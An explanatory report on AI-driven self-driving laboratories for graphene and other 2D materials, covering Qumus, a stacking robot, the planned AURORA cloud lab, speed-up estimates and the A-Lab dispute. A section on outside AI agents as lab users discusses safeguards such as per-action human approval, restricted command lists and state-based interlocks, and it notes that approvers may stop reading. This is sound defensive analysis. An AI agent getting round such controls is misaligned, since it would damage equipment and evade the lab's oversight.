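*Qumus* reports four main tests. In the first, the researchers asked for a graphene flake five times with each of six language models. All six models could do the job. The researchers measured consistency by the share of attempts that succeeded, then rescaled the scores so that the best model always got 5 out of 5. A model with a top score was therefore at least as consistent as the others, but may have failed some of its attempts.

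The AI came closest to choosing the next experiment in the second test. The researchers erased the system's records and asked for a graphene flake larger than 200 square micrometres. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could vary four settings: temperature, heating time, the number of times the robot rubbed the tape, and peeling speed. After each attempt, it looked at the flakes and proposed new settings, moving back towards earlier ones when a change made the results worse. It succeeded on the fifth attempt, after more than four hours, with no human help.

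So the system did use its results to choose what to do next. This may not have helped, though, because the first attempt had only just missed the target and the researchers did not report what happened when the robot repeated the same settings. If every attempt had a 30 per cent chance of success whatever the settings, at least one of the five would succeed 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Chance could easily matter this much, since Courtney and colleagues' wafers varied widely and peeling speed explained little of the variation.

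The strong first guess suggests one advantage of language models. The researchers think it probably came from knowledge the model gained in training, which they could not erase along with the laboratory's records. A Bayesian optimiser that starts without data usually needs its first few trials to find out which settings are reasonable. However, a language model's stated reasons do not provide a tested estimate of uncertainty like σ. A laboratory could combine the two by letting a language model suggest options and a statistical model choose among them.

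The third test measured how well the system recovered from mistakes. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro in charge, a researcher removed a chip while the system was working on it. The cameras showed that it was missing, so the system peeled another. One of the agents then mislabelled the new boron nitride as graphene, and the search found no boron nitride flakes. The lead agent detected that the database was still empty and ordered a third chip, which worked.

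The system recovered both times, but it detected the false label only because the search found nothing. A wrong label that led to a plausible flake might have gone unnoticed until someone measured the finished device. Qumus's databases would help to trace such an error, because they link each result to the chip, the images and the AI decisions behind it.

In the final test, the system made the graphene transistor in about 90 minutes, with 30 steps and 18 decisions by the AI. All the steps worked, but a single demonstration does not establish a success rate. The user asked only for "a graphene transistor", so the AI had to choose the layers and their arrangement on the contacts. A conventional search program worked out the exact positions and rotations.

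The researchers published microscope images of the transistor but no electrical measurements, so they have not shown that it works as a transistor. The experiment also stopped before the most important part of the cycle for AURORA, in which one device's behaviour helps to choose the next. The researchers call Qumus "the first closed-loop AI quantum material experimentalist". It did close the loop for peeling, using one attempt to choose new settings for the next, but not for devices. Graphene and boron nitride were already familiar materials, so Qumus's achievement was to make them with very little human help.

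### A robot that learns how to stack

Li and colleagues' robot uses its own records to improve a much smaller part of the work, the control of its stamp. The robot made 100 twisted graphene stacks in about 200 hours and recorded video, temperature and the position of every moving part during each one. The researchers trained the control software on data from about 70 stacks.

They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Their method, called soft actor-critic, trains two kinds of neural network. The actor proposes a change, such as lowering the stamp slightly or raising the temperature. The critic uses past records to estimate how much reward will follow. At each step, the method counts

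r + αH

where r is the reward, H measures how random the actor's choices are and α sets how much the randomness counts. The training aims for a large total over all the steps. Including H keeps the actor from settling too early on one way of working, much as expected improvement gives some credit to uncertain options.

Training mainly improved how steadily the contact between the stamp and the chip spread. The speed, which had varied widely, stayed much closer to the target. A steady speed should help, since sudden movements can wrinkle the layers or make them slip.

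It is not clear how much the training improved the stacks themselves. Li and colleagues say they designed the reward to favour accurate twist angles and positions. But the headline accuracy figures, including the finding that 49.5 per cent of the stacks were within 2 micrometres of the intended position, combine stacks made before and after the training.

The researchers' typical error in the moiré pattern was about half a degree, while they put the tolerance for magic-angle graphene at about 0.2 degrees either way. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, about 31 per cent of stacks aimed at the magic angle would fall within the tolerance. That could still be better than working by hand, since the researchers cite yields below one in 20 for some devices of this kind. However, those yields count finished devices, not stacks, and the researchers studied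 only one of their own devices in detail at low temperature.

People did much of the work on that device, including choosing its angle and measuring it. Superconductivity at that angle was already known, and the software did not use the result to choose another stack.

The device also shows how bad records could mislead a laboratory like AURORA. Its twist was about 1.3 degrees before the last layer went on, but 1.07 to 1.19 degrees in the finished device, depending on which contacts the researchers used. If the software had recorded only the earlier value, it would have associated superconductivity with 1.3 degrees and aimed the next stacks at the wrong angle. The loop therefore needs the finished device's angle, with its uncertainty, as well as the requested angle.

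### Adjusting a peel while it happens

Davari and colleagues describe a field with much less automation, but their review cites no work later than 2025, so they probably wrote it before these two systems appeared. They found that most groups still develop and use machines for peeling, finding and stacking flakes as "stand-alone modules". In their comparison of methods, only a reel-to-reel peeling machine got a high rating for "automation readiness", and it is unsuitable for making monolayers.

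None of the peeling machines that Davari and colleagues surveyed could adjust its settings during a peel. They suggest adding optical or force sensors so that a machine could, for instance, change how it peels when the crystal sticks more strongly than expected. This might reduce the variation that Courtney and colleagues saw between wafers.

The review does not cover Qumus or the robot for twisted stacks, nor the older peeling robot that used Bayesian optimisation. Qumus is an exception to the pattern of separate modules, but the finding about peeling still seems to hold. Qumus and the Bayesian robot used the results of one peel to choose settings for the next, so they could not save the flakes from the first.

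Stacking robots are further ahead than peeling robots in adjusting to what happens as they work. Li and colleagues' robot corrects its movement while the stamp is touching the chip, and Qumus lifts a flake only after the contact area covers all of it plus a safety margin. If similar control during peeling made flakes more consistent, devices might vary less, and the software that chooses the next device could learn more from each one.

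Davari and colleagues describe a complete self-driving laboratory as a future possibility. It would grow the original crystals, make and measure devices, analyse the data and form the next hypothesis. They recommend giving the software physical models of how layers stick and break, which could help most early on, when a laboratory has few results to learn from.

### Better recipes, known devices and new materials

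A self-driving laboratory could improve a recipe, reproduce a known device or discover a new material, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. To improve a recipe for something people have already chosen to make, such as a large graphene flake, the laboratory must find one that beats the old recipe over repeated trials. To reproduce a known device, it must also show that the finished device behaves as expected. For a discovery, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so researchers have to rule out faults and check that other copies behave the same way.

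Magic-angle graphene would make a good practice problem for AURORA. The team could let the software choose any angle from 0 to 5 degrees and count how many stacks it needed to find superconductivity. If every stack came out at the chosen angle, a random choice would fall within 0.2 degrees of the magic angle, 1.1 degrees, about 8 per cent of the time. Random search would therefore take 12 or 13 stacks on average, and the software would have to beat that. The test would be unfair for a language model, though, because the answer would almost certainly be in its training data.

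This problem is also difficult for Bayesian optimisation, which works best when similar options have similar scores, so that a fairly good result points towards a better one. If the score were the temperature at which a stack superconducts, almost every angle far from 1.1 degrees would score zero, and the software would have no basis for choosing which direction to search. A better score might include something that changes more gradually, such as how strongly the electrons repel each other compared with their energy of motion. Physicists know to look for this in twisted graphene because they already partly understand its superconductivity, but in an unfamiliar material they might not know which quantity to use.

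The software may also be unlikely to propose repeating a surprising result. Once a device has a high score, the expected improvement from making another copy is usually low, because the model can already predict the copy's score fairly well. But when a result might be a discovery, the second and third copies may be the most important devices to make. AURORA's team could reserve some of the robots' time for repeats, whatever the software proposes.

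## How will researchers elsewhere run the experiments?

Most outside researchers will probably use AURORA's robots in Utah, while the Arkansas laboratory tests new equipment and software before the Utah site adopts them. People on site will still have to supply crystals, load machines and fix faults. AURORA has not announced when it will open, what it will charge or how it will choose its users. At earlier cloud laboratories, remote experiments required a lot of training, programming and technicians' time.

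### Testing in Arkansas, running in Utah

The University of Utah calls the arrangement between the two sites "Fork-Validate-Merge", after a practice in software engineering. Programmers who want to change a working program often copy, or "fork", it first. They test their changes on the copy and merge them into the original only once they work. In AURORA, Utah's robots are the original, or "production branch", and the MonArk laboratory in Fayetteville is the "development sandbox".

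Suppose the Arkansas team wants to try a new peeling routine that pulls the tape more slowly. The change would go through three stages:

1. Fork: an engineer copies the current control program and lowers the speed in the copy. Utah's robots carry on with the old routine.
2. Validate: the Arkansas robot peels a batch of wafers with each routine, and the team counts useful monolayers, torn flakes and jams.
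3. Merge: if the new routine is better, Utah installs it and checks that it works on the robots there. The team keeps the old version in case it has to go back.

The second stage could take a while. If AURORA's wafers varied as much as Courtney and colleagues' did, and the new routine raised the average from 11 useful monolayers to 14, the team would need about 44 wafers with each routine for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

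Merging is also harder with machines than with software. Unlike copies of a program, two robots can have different motors and tape and work in rooms with different humidity, so a routine that works in Fayetteville might fail in Salt Lake City. If Arkansas has tested a new instrument, Utah will need its own before anyone there can use it. Neither university has said how similar the two sets of machines are, or how well a change must perform to pass. But with this arrangement, a bad routine should waste crystals in Arkansas rather than ruin an outside user's experiment in Utah.

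### What each site will offer

Luu told the University of Arkansas that someone in Little Rock or Fort Smith would be able to reach the infrastructure "with one click on the website". The robots they ran would probably be in Salt Lake City. In the same announcement, Churchill says new tools will move to "the production system in Utah, where researchers across the country can use them". A caption in the SCI Institute's *University of Utah Selected for Elite National Network of AI-driven "Cloud Laboratories"* also refers to controlling Utah's robots over the internet. Under NSF's rules, each laboratory in the programme is at a single physical site.

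Arkansas may let some outsiders operate its machines, especially people helping to test them. The lab would be inconvenient for routine work, though, because engineers will keep changing the equipment.

MonArk already offers a different kind of access, in which its staff and robots make or measure devices for outsiders. Slides from NNCI, a national network of nanotechnology laboratories, describe pilot users in 2023 and plans to welcome outside users in 2024, and list six full-time staff and ten graduate students. Besides the refrigerator for electrical tests, Davari Dolatabadi and colleagues list a magnetometer and several instruments for studying materials with light.

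Someone who only wants a finished device may do as well with this service as with remote control. Remote control is more useful to a researcher who wants to change the plan after seeing the flakes, or to run one procedure with many small variations.

AURORA has not announced an opening date, but NSF's call for proposals set deadlines counted from the start of each award. The dates below assume that AURORA's award started in July 2026, when Utah announced the award.

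| Stage | Deadline | Date for AURORA |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha: first release to users, while the team develops the software and procedures | 1 year | July 2027 |
| Beta: the team has run complete experiments from start to finish | 1.5 years | January 2028 |
| User service: ready for "friendly" users from outside the project | 2 years | July 2028 |
| New users, recruited through workshops | Years 3 and 4 | July 2028 to July 2030 |

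A researcher with no connection to the project might have to wait until the second half of 2028 to use the laboratory. NSF wants new users earlier if the equipment is fully working. It also releases the money one year at a time, partly based on progress, which gives the team a reason to keep to the schedule.

Each laboratory must recruit users through workshops, review the candidates and train the ones it selects. AURORA has not published its selection criteria or explained how it will queue jobs, although Sparks says that a community-college student will be able to run the same robot "on the same day" as a professor down the hall. A first-come, first-served queue would treat them equally unless the professor had already submitted many jobs. NSF required applicants to explain how they would vet users and divide time among them, so the team presumably has a plan.

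Fees are also unknown. The Molecular Foundry at Berkeley Lab, one of AURORA's partners, chooses users by peer review and charges nothing if they intend to publish. ExFAB, an NSF-funded facility for engineering microbes, covers the costs of every proposal it approves. AURORA could also offer free access while its grant lasts, but NSF expects each laboratory to plan how it will operate after federal funding ends, so fees could come later.

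### What CloudLab contributes

CloudLab lends researchers whole computers, on which they can replace all the software, including the operating system. It has more than 1,800 machines at the University of Utah, the University of Wisconsin and Clemson University, according to its manual (CloudLab, 2026). Rob Ricci, AURORA's data lead, helped design CloudLab. Duplyakin, Ricci and colleagues (2019) report that nearly 4,000 users ran more than 79,000 experiments in its first four years, or about 20 per user.

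Utah has long experience giving outside users access to shared machines and helping them repeat one another's work. A CloudLab user can save a description of an experiment's hardware and software, which someone else can use to set up the same experiment. AURORA could do something similar with a file that lists a stack's crystals, flake sizes, twist angle and machine settings. Another user could then rerun the file or change one line of it.

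The comparison with computing has limits. CloudLab can serve many people at once because it has so many computers, whereas AURORA will have far fewer robots. CloudLab can also reset a computer to a known state between users, but AURORA cannot restore a torn flake. No two crystals are quite the same, so rerunning a saved file would repeat the instructions on slightly different material.

### A remote job from request to data

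The University of Utah has published a list of AURORA's stages but no detailed account of a remote job. Suppose a physicist in Fort Smith wants two sheets of graphene with a twist of 1.1 degrees, sealed between sheets of boron nitride. The job might go like this:

1. Request: the physicist logs in and describes the stack, perhaps with help from an AI model. Software checks that the machines can make it and adds the job to the queue.
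2. Peeling: a robot peels graphite and boron nitride onto chips. Someone on site has already stocked the crystals, tape and chips.
3. Selection: a microscope photographs the chips and software suggests flakes. The physicist looks at the images and rejects a flake with a crack in it.
4. Stacking: the robot assembles the flakes and the laboratory measures the twist angle. If it is 0.8 degrees, the physicist decides whether to continue or start again.
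5. Fabrication: the laboratory cuts the stack to shape, adds metal contacts and wires it into a package. Staff will probably have to carry it between some of the tools.
6. Measurement: someone loads the device into the refrigerator. Once it is cold, the physicist can change the voltages and watch the current from Fort Smith.
7. Archiving: the system stores the measurements with a record of how the laboratory made the device, and the physicist downloads both.

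For the first step, NSF suggests "digital twins", software models of a laboratory that can show whether an experiment is feasible before robots run it.

Remote access should work best for choosing flakes and taking electrical measurements, because people in the laboratory also do these jobs at a screen. It is least useful when something physical goes wrong. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a chemistry robot that people or AI agents can operate over the internet, though they cannot see or touch its equipment. A technician does the physical work and answers prompts that appear only on the robot's own computer, so a remote user cannot confirm, for example, that someone has connected a gas line.

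NSF wants laboratories to employ staff who can help users promptly during an experiment. If a chip jams overnight, someone must be on call or the job must wait. AURORA has not announced its staffing hours or said whether it will send finished devices to users, who may want to test them with their own instruments.

### Why the laboratory will log every setting

Utah says AURORA will log every parameter, which should help users work out why supposedly identical devices differ. For instance, if it records the humidity during every peel, another user could test Courtney and colleagues' suspicion that humidity matters, without peeling any crystals.

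NSF wants laboratories to share their experimental results and other data, including data on calibration, the laboratory environment and how the machines operated. It wants this sharing to start at the beginning. Each procedure must also produce a report on its methods, quality checks and analysis, so that other people can audit or repeat it.

AI models need records of failures as well as successes. Suppose the archive contained only good stacks, and the robot had picked up all their flakes at 80°C. A model trained on this archive would have no basis for predicting whether 100°C would work too. Records of flakes that tore or slipped at other temperatures would help. Researchers seldom publish such failures in full, but a robot can log them automatically.

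The terms in the records also have to mean the same thing in every laboratory. A "temperature" could be that of the heater, the stamp or the chip, and these can differ by many degrees. According to NSF, the Astera Institute, a science philanthropy, is contributing more than $20 million to the programme, partly to standardise such descriptions. AURORA will also need to log the version of each routine, since Utah's robots will change whenever the team merges an update from Arkansas. Otherwise a model might attribute an improvement to a new crystal when it came from a new way of peeling.

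Even a complete log leaves out whatever the sensors cannot measure, such as how well the glue has spread under a flake. Sharing everything may also put off some users, such as a company that wants to file a patent before its rivals see a device, or a student who wants to publish first. NSF wants both industrial users and open data, and AURORA has not said how long users can keep their results private.

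### AI agents as users

Utah says "scientists and AI agents anywhere in the country" will be able to design, run and analyse experiments. An outside user's agent would be separate from the AI that AURORA's team plans to use to choose devices. Utah has not explained what such an agent could do without a person's approval, or who would be responsible if it damaged a machine.

In its call for proposals, NSF asks each laboratory for access controls, checks on users and their experiments, and ways to monitor use and prevent misuse. The call leaves most details to the laboratories and has no separate rules for AI agents. It excludes companies on the US government's lists of Chinese military companies. It also has biosecurity requirements, but at AURORA an agent's mistake would be more likely to break equipment or ruin a sample than to create a biological hazard.

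One safeguard is to make a person approve each action. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) can read laboratory data freely but needs the user's permission to change anything. This is practical for short jobs, but Qumus took 30 steps to make one simple transistor, and a user who has to approve dozens of steps may soon stop reading them.

A laboratory can instead restrict the requests an agent can make. In *PUDA* (2026), the agent picks from named commands and supplies the settings, but cannot rewrite the code that drives the machines during an experiment. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that proposes actions, which separate software must authorise before the instrument runs them. That system has a list of approved methods and a first-come, first-served queue, and the researcher can stop the agent.

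An approved list would fit well with Fork-Validate-Merge, because Utah could add each new routine once Arkansas had tested it. The drawback is that an agent in Utah could combine approved routines in new ways but could not try a completely new one.

Even an approved command can do harm if it runs at the wrong time. Masubuchi and colleagues' robot heats its stamp to 185°C to release a finished stack, but heating the stamp while it is still in the air could lose the stack. *La Agente Óptima* handles this kind of problem by modelling the robot as a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. AURORA could use the same approach to block the release temperature until the stamp is touching the chip. The chemistry robot's designers also give each person a separate digital key, so the log shows who was behind each command.

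These safeguards are easier to apply when a laboratory knows its users. *Clarus* (2026) argues that existing automated laboratories have not settled how unfamiliar agents should find, request and use someone else's equipment, or how the owner should audit them. AURORA will have to settle this if it accepts agents from across the country. It could start by accepting only agents that work under the account of a person it has already vetted.

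### The record of earlier cloud laboratories

The hope behind cloud laboratories is that scientists will write programs for their experiments and a remote facility will carry them out (Armer et al., 2023). Companies have been selling such services for years, mainly to biologists and chemists.

One of them, Emerald Cloud Lab, was founded by two Carnegie Mellon alumni. According to its *Cloud Case*, a customer called Pragma Bio ran 1,208 samples in the first quarter of 2024 through instruments that separate and identify chemicals. The work took technicians about 578 hours, which is nearly half an hour per sample and more than a full-time job for one person. Writing the code for each protocol took about 65 minutes.

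The company presents this as a success, and Pragma did process many samples. But the technicians' hours show how much human work an automated laboratory can still need. AURORA may need even more per sample, because a robot can handle standard vials of liquid more easily than flakes of different shapes.

Programming was also a problem for new users. *Open-source methods for DNA manipulation in a cloud lab* reports finding no public code for basic biology procedures in cloud laboratories and very little material for learning to write it. The paper calls this "an enormous barrier to entry" and provides a set of tested protocols for Emerald's system.

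Carnegie Mellon set out to build the first university-owned cloud laboratory. Castellanos (2021) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that it would cost $40 million, have about 200 types of machine and be complete by summer 2022. That is twice AURORA's budget, although AURORA starts with existing machines. Users of the CMU Cloud Lab must complete training before they get access, and they can adapt its public protocols. So "one click" may be a fair description for trained users with some experience, but probably not for newcomers.

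Programming experiments may be easier at AURORA, since language models can now write much of the code. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* edits an experiment as a scientist instructs and shows it as a diagram, which the scientist can also change directly. But the scientist still has to know enough to recognise a bad plan. NSF expects even first-time users of its cloud laboratories to have laboratory experience.

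Many small colleges could not afford commercial prices. Strateos, another cloud laboratory company, said that screening a collection of molecules for possible drugs cost from more than $100,000 to more than $500,000, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?*. The society suggests that a university negotiate one deal for everybody, so that small research groups don't have to pay from their own grants. Drug screening is very different from AURORA's work, but these prices show why AURORA's promise to community colleges depends so much on its fees.

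Some scientists also distrust data from a laboratory they have never visited. In an article republished by Human Progress, Rebecca Doerge, a dean at Carnegie Mellon, recalls senior colleagues saying, "If I don't see it with my own eyes, it doesn't exist." AURORA's images and logs might persuade some of them. For a 2D device, they may also want a second copy that behaves the same way.

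## How much faster could the search become?

Machines can already catalogue in hours as many flakes as a person could find in months. Finishing a device takes much longer, because it also needs circuits, a refrigerator and careful measurement. If robots speed up only the peeling, searching and stacking, the laboratory may finish each device less than one and a half times as fast as before. Larger gains would require making several devices at once, or choosing them well enough to need fewer.

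### What could shrink from months to minutes?

Luu told the University of Arkansas that a procedure that once took months "will take hours or minutes". A three-month procedure would be about 440 times faster if it took five hours, and about 26,000 times faster if it took five minutes.

Luu did not specify the procedure. The remark follows a sentence about using AI to identify promising quantum materials. Identifying one could mean predicting a good material on a computer, finding a good flake on a chip, or making a device and showing that it works.

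A computer may well make a prediction in minutes, but someone still has to test it. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), researchers already predict materials orders of magnitude faster than they can make them. Faster predictions would therefore mostly add to the number of materials waiting to be made and tested.

Finding flakes fits Luu's description best. Masubuchi and colleagues reported that their microscope took 12,000 images an hour and found more than 400 graphene monolayers, with under 7 per cent false detections. They allowed 20 minutes for a person to find one flake for a stack. At those rates, 4,000 monolayers would take the machine 10 hours and a person about 1,330 hours, or nearly eight months of 40-hour weeks. The comparison overstates the practical gain, because nobody needs 4,000 flakes for one stack. Automation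 still cut the procedure from months to hours, but in 2018, long before AURORA.

The planned equipment can't make and test a device in minutes, because a refrigerator that reaches a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero typically takes about a day to cool.

### The speed of each stage

Crystals must be grown first, which often takes days or weeks. AURORA's robots won't shorten this stage because their planned sequence starts with peeling. The laboratory can keep a stock of familiar crystals, but a search that needs an unfamiliar one may have to wait for someone to grow it.

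Published figures allow a rough comparison for the next three stages. The 20-minute figures in the table are Masubuchi and colleagues' assumptions about a trained person, not measurements.

| Step | By hand | By machine | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling 5 centimetres of tape off a wafer | 50 seconds | 8 minutes (Courtney and colleagues) | 10 times slower |
| Finding one graphene monolayer | 20 minutes | 9 seconds (Masubuchi and colleagues) | About 130 times faster |
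| Stacking one peeled flake | 20 minutes | 15 minutes (Masubuchi and colleagues) | 1.3 times faster |
| Stacking one piece of grown film | 20 minutes, if it takes as long as a peeled flake | 2 minutes (Mannix and Ye) | 10 times faster |

The machine peels more slowly than a person because Courtney and colleagues chose a gentle speed of 100 micrometres per second, a tenth of the typical speed by hand. The slower speed matters little if the machine can run unattended.

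Search times are hard to compare because they cover different areas. Davari and colleagues give 190 seconds to scan one chip with one system and 60 minutes to scan a whole wafer with Courtney and colleagues' system. The first figure comes from *Fully automated identification of 2D material samples* (Greplova, Gold and colleagues, 2019), which gives it per square centimetre. A wafer 10 centimetres across covers about 79 square centimetres, so that system would take just over four hours to scan it. If Courtney and colleagues' wafers are about that size, their system is faster, despite the longer time listed for it. A third system, by Uslu and colleagues, scans 25 square centimetres an hour, or one every 144 seconds.

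The searches also had different targets. Greplova and colleagues wanted boron nitride flakes 10 to 90 nanometres thick, which are much easier to see than monolayers. They scanned at only 10 times magnification, after someone had spent a few minutes setting the area and focus. A person then had to check the results, because only about 55 per cent of the flakes the software selected were useful. That figure depends on who is judging, since three people who reviewed the same 100 selected flakes accepted 73, 51 and 45.

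After stacking, staff pattern the circuit. They coat the stack with a light- or electron-sensitive film, write the pattern, develop it, deposit metal and wash away the excess. This commonly takes a day or more, partly because people carry the chip between tools. Cooling takes about another day, and electrical measurements can take hours to weeks, depending on how many voltages and temperatures the physicist wants to try. Software can plot the results immediately, but deciding whether an odd signal is a discovery or a bad contact takes longer and may require making another device.

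### Where the 120 hours come from

The most striking figure for stacking by hand is the 120 hours that a 29-layer stack would take. Nobody timed a person doing this. Masubuchi and colleagues calculated it from

T = (A + B)N/(1 − p)^N

where A is the time to find a flake, B is the time to stack it, N is the number of layers and p is the chance that a pickup fails. With A and B at 20 minutes each, 29 layers take 19.3 hours if nothing goes wrong. At a failure rate of 6 per cent, a person needs six attempts on average, which brings the total to about 116 hours.

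The formula charges every failed attempt for all 29 layers. In practice a person who tore the fifth flake would stop there and start again. Counting only the layers that the person actually tried to add, the expected number of pickups is

((1 − p)^(−N) − 1)/p

which comes to about 84. At 40 minutes each, that is 56 hours, so the usual figure may be about twice too high even on its own assumptions. On the other hand, 6 per cent is an optimistic failure rate. At 10 per cent, the corrected total would be about 135 hours.

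Masubuchi and colleagues' robot made its 29-layer stack in under 32 hours of machine time, with under 6 hours of human work. Compared with 56 hours by hand, it was a little under twice as fast and took about a tenth of the human time. These figures leave out earlier and later steps, such as growing the crystals and making the stack into a device.

Mannix and Ye's Vacuum Assembly Robot stacked up to 30 layers an hour. The stacking itself was about 10 times as fast as a person's, as the table shows, though most of the twist angles were random. Comparing the robot's rate with the manual rate of 29 layers in 120 hours gives a ratio of more than 120, but those 120 hours include finding the flakes and repeating failed attempts, whereas the robot started with ready-cut pieces of grown film.

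### From faster steps to a faster device

Suppose a device takes 10 days to make, and peeling, searching and stacking take 3 of those days (these numbers are invented). If robots do those three steps ten times as fast, the steps take 0.3 days and the device takes 7.3. The whole process is then 10/7.3, or about 1.4, times as fast.

Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the time becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

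S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.3, even infinitely fast robots would make the whole process only 1.43 times faster. To make it 100 times faster, the laboratory would have to speed up stages that account for at least 99 per cent of the time. The cooling and measuring therefore matter a great deal to Luu's claim.

Making devices in batches could save more time. Suppose the laboratory makes four stacks and then takes them through the last 7 days of work together. The robots would need 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 days to make the stacks, so all four devices would be ready after 8.2 days. Making four devices one after another by hand would take 40 days, nearly five times as long.

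Part of this speedup comes from batching, which a person can do too. Making four stacks by hand would take 12 days, and the shared 7 days would bring the total to 19. The robots cut that to 8.2 days, making the process 2.3 times as fast. With 20 devices in a batch, it would be about five times as fast, but only if the later tools could handle that many. The Arkansas refrigerator has wiring for only about four.

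Batches also give the software fewer chances to use earlier results. If the lab makes 12 devices one at a time, the software can use earlier results for 11 of its choices, and the search takes about 88 days. In three batches of four, the search takes about 25 days, but the software gets new results only twice before its last choice. Batches are clearly better for a broad first survey. Later, when one result could rule out most of the remaining options, waiting for it may save more time.

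A robot that ran all 168 hours of the week would work 4.2 times as long as a person on a 40-hour week. The extra hours would help only with steps that now wait for a person. The refrigerator already cools overnight, and Masubuchi and colleagues' robot would gain little from running at night because a person has to confirm each pickup.

A robot running unattended can break down when no one is there to fix it. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic powders day and night. A jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the work, and the robots can't always recover on their own. The system alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. Peeled flakes are more fragile than cups of powder, so AURORA may need help at least as often.

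### Needing fewer devices

AI could also shorten the search by choosing better experiments. Researchers measure this with the acceleration factor:

AF = (experiments the reference method needs)/(experiments the AI needs)

The speedup is the number of experiments random search needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs to reach the same result. If random search finds a good enough material after 60 experiments and the software finds one after 10, the speedup is 6.

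That is also the median in a review by Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, which lists 33 acceleration factors from 1.3 to 100. They come from batteries, catalysts, solar cells and other materials, and the methods they use as a baseline vary a good deal. These are some of them:

| What the software optimised | Baseline | Source of the data | Acceleration factor |
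|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity and heating temperature of metal films | Random search | Simulation based on earlier experiments | 100 |
| Light emission from quantum dots (tiny crystals) | Settings spread evenly over the range | New experiments | 37.5 |
| Toughness of small barrel-shaped structures | Grid of settings | New experiments | 18 or 56 |
| Optical response of gold nanoparticles | Random search | New experiments | 10 |
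| Stability of films under light and heat | Grid of settings | New experiments | 2.5 |
| Temperature for making a material | People | Simulation | 1.3 |

The speedup in the toughness experiment depends on the target. The software needed 18 times fewer experiments to match the grid's best result and 56 times fewer to reach the software's own best result.

The quantum-dot figure of 37.5 overstates the speedup. Researchers first ran 150 experiments with evenly spread settings, then let the software choose the settings, and it beat their best result within four rounds. The figure is 150 divided by 4, but the software had trained on those 150 experiments, so it needed them as well as its own four rounds.

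Most of the baselines are also weak, since no physicist chooses stacks at random. Only two of the 33 factors use people as the baseline, and both are 1.3. One compares random search with people, so it doesn't measure any gain from AI. The other comes from a test with a single setting, temperature, in which people needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best value and the software needed 10.

Adesiji and colleagues describe a more demanding contest, in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable features. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth experiment, the software was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. This suggests that physicists should choose AURORA's first few devices, or at least give the software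 their knowledge to start with.

The software's advantage over random search usually peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting. A stack with five settings, such as the thicknesses of three layers and two twist angles, would therefore need 50 to 100 devices. At 8.2 days per batch of four, that would take three and a half to seven months. Overlapping the batches would shorten the search, but it would still take far longer than a few hours.

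Random measurement errors slow the search further. When Adesiji and colleagues added such errors to their simulations, the number of experiments needed rose sharply if the best settings occupied a small part of the range. Magic-angle graphene's best settings are similarly confined, and its devices vary a lot from copy to copy.

The acceleration factor measures only the number of experiments, so the gain from running fewer experiments multiplies the gain from running each one faster. If random search needed 60 of the invented devices at 10 days each, it would take 600 days. Software that needed 10 devices at 7.3 days each would take 73 days, about eight times less. With an acceleration factor of 1.3 instead of 6, the combined gain would be only 1.8. AURORA's real factor could be higher or lower than either, since none of the 33 comes from stacks of 2D materials.

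### What the A-Lab made in 17 days

The A-Lab shows how much a claim about speed depends on what researchers count. The lab belongs to the University of California, Berkeley, and Berkeley Lab, one of AURORA's partners. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a full loop of choosing recipes, making materials and testing the results. The software took its targets from a database of materials that calculations predict to be stable, and based its first recipes on published ones for similar compounds. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms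 are arranged. If less than half of the product was the target, the software tried another recipe.

The laboratory tested 353 recipes, or about 21 a day, by running several samples in parallel around the clock. The chemistry was no faster, since each sample still spent four hours at its full temperature. At that rate, a furnace that held one sample at a time could have processed at most six a day. AURORA could copy this approach only if it had enough equipment for its own slow stages.

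Within weeks Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, took to the social network X to raise serious problems with the analysis. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that the laboratory had made the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

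Palgrave then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others in writing a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 compounds, including two that people had helped to make after the 17 days, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They made two main objections.

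One criticism was that the software was bad at interpreting the X-ray patterns. It used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match does not prove that the model is right, because a different crystal, or a mixture of known ones, may match just as well. The critics argued that the team should have ruled out the known materials first.

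The other objection concerned disorder. In many crystals, two elements share the same set of positions at random. If potassium replaces some of the sodium in table salt, for example, the potassium atoms can sit anywhere a sodium atom could. The database contained only perfectly ordered crystals, because those are easier to calculate, so it could list an ordered version of a compound as new when chemists already knew the disordered version. Leeman and colleagues thought this explained about two thirds of the claimed successes.

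In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had analysed the X-ray patterns again by hand, and reviewers had checked the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left the other four inconclusive. The team also removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the software's training data, which made the result 36 successes out of 57.

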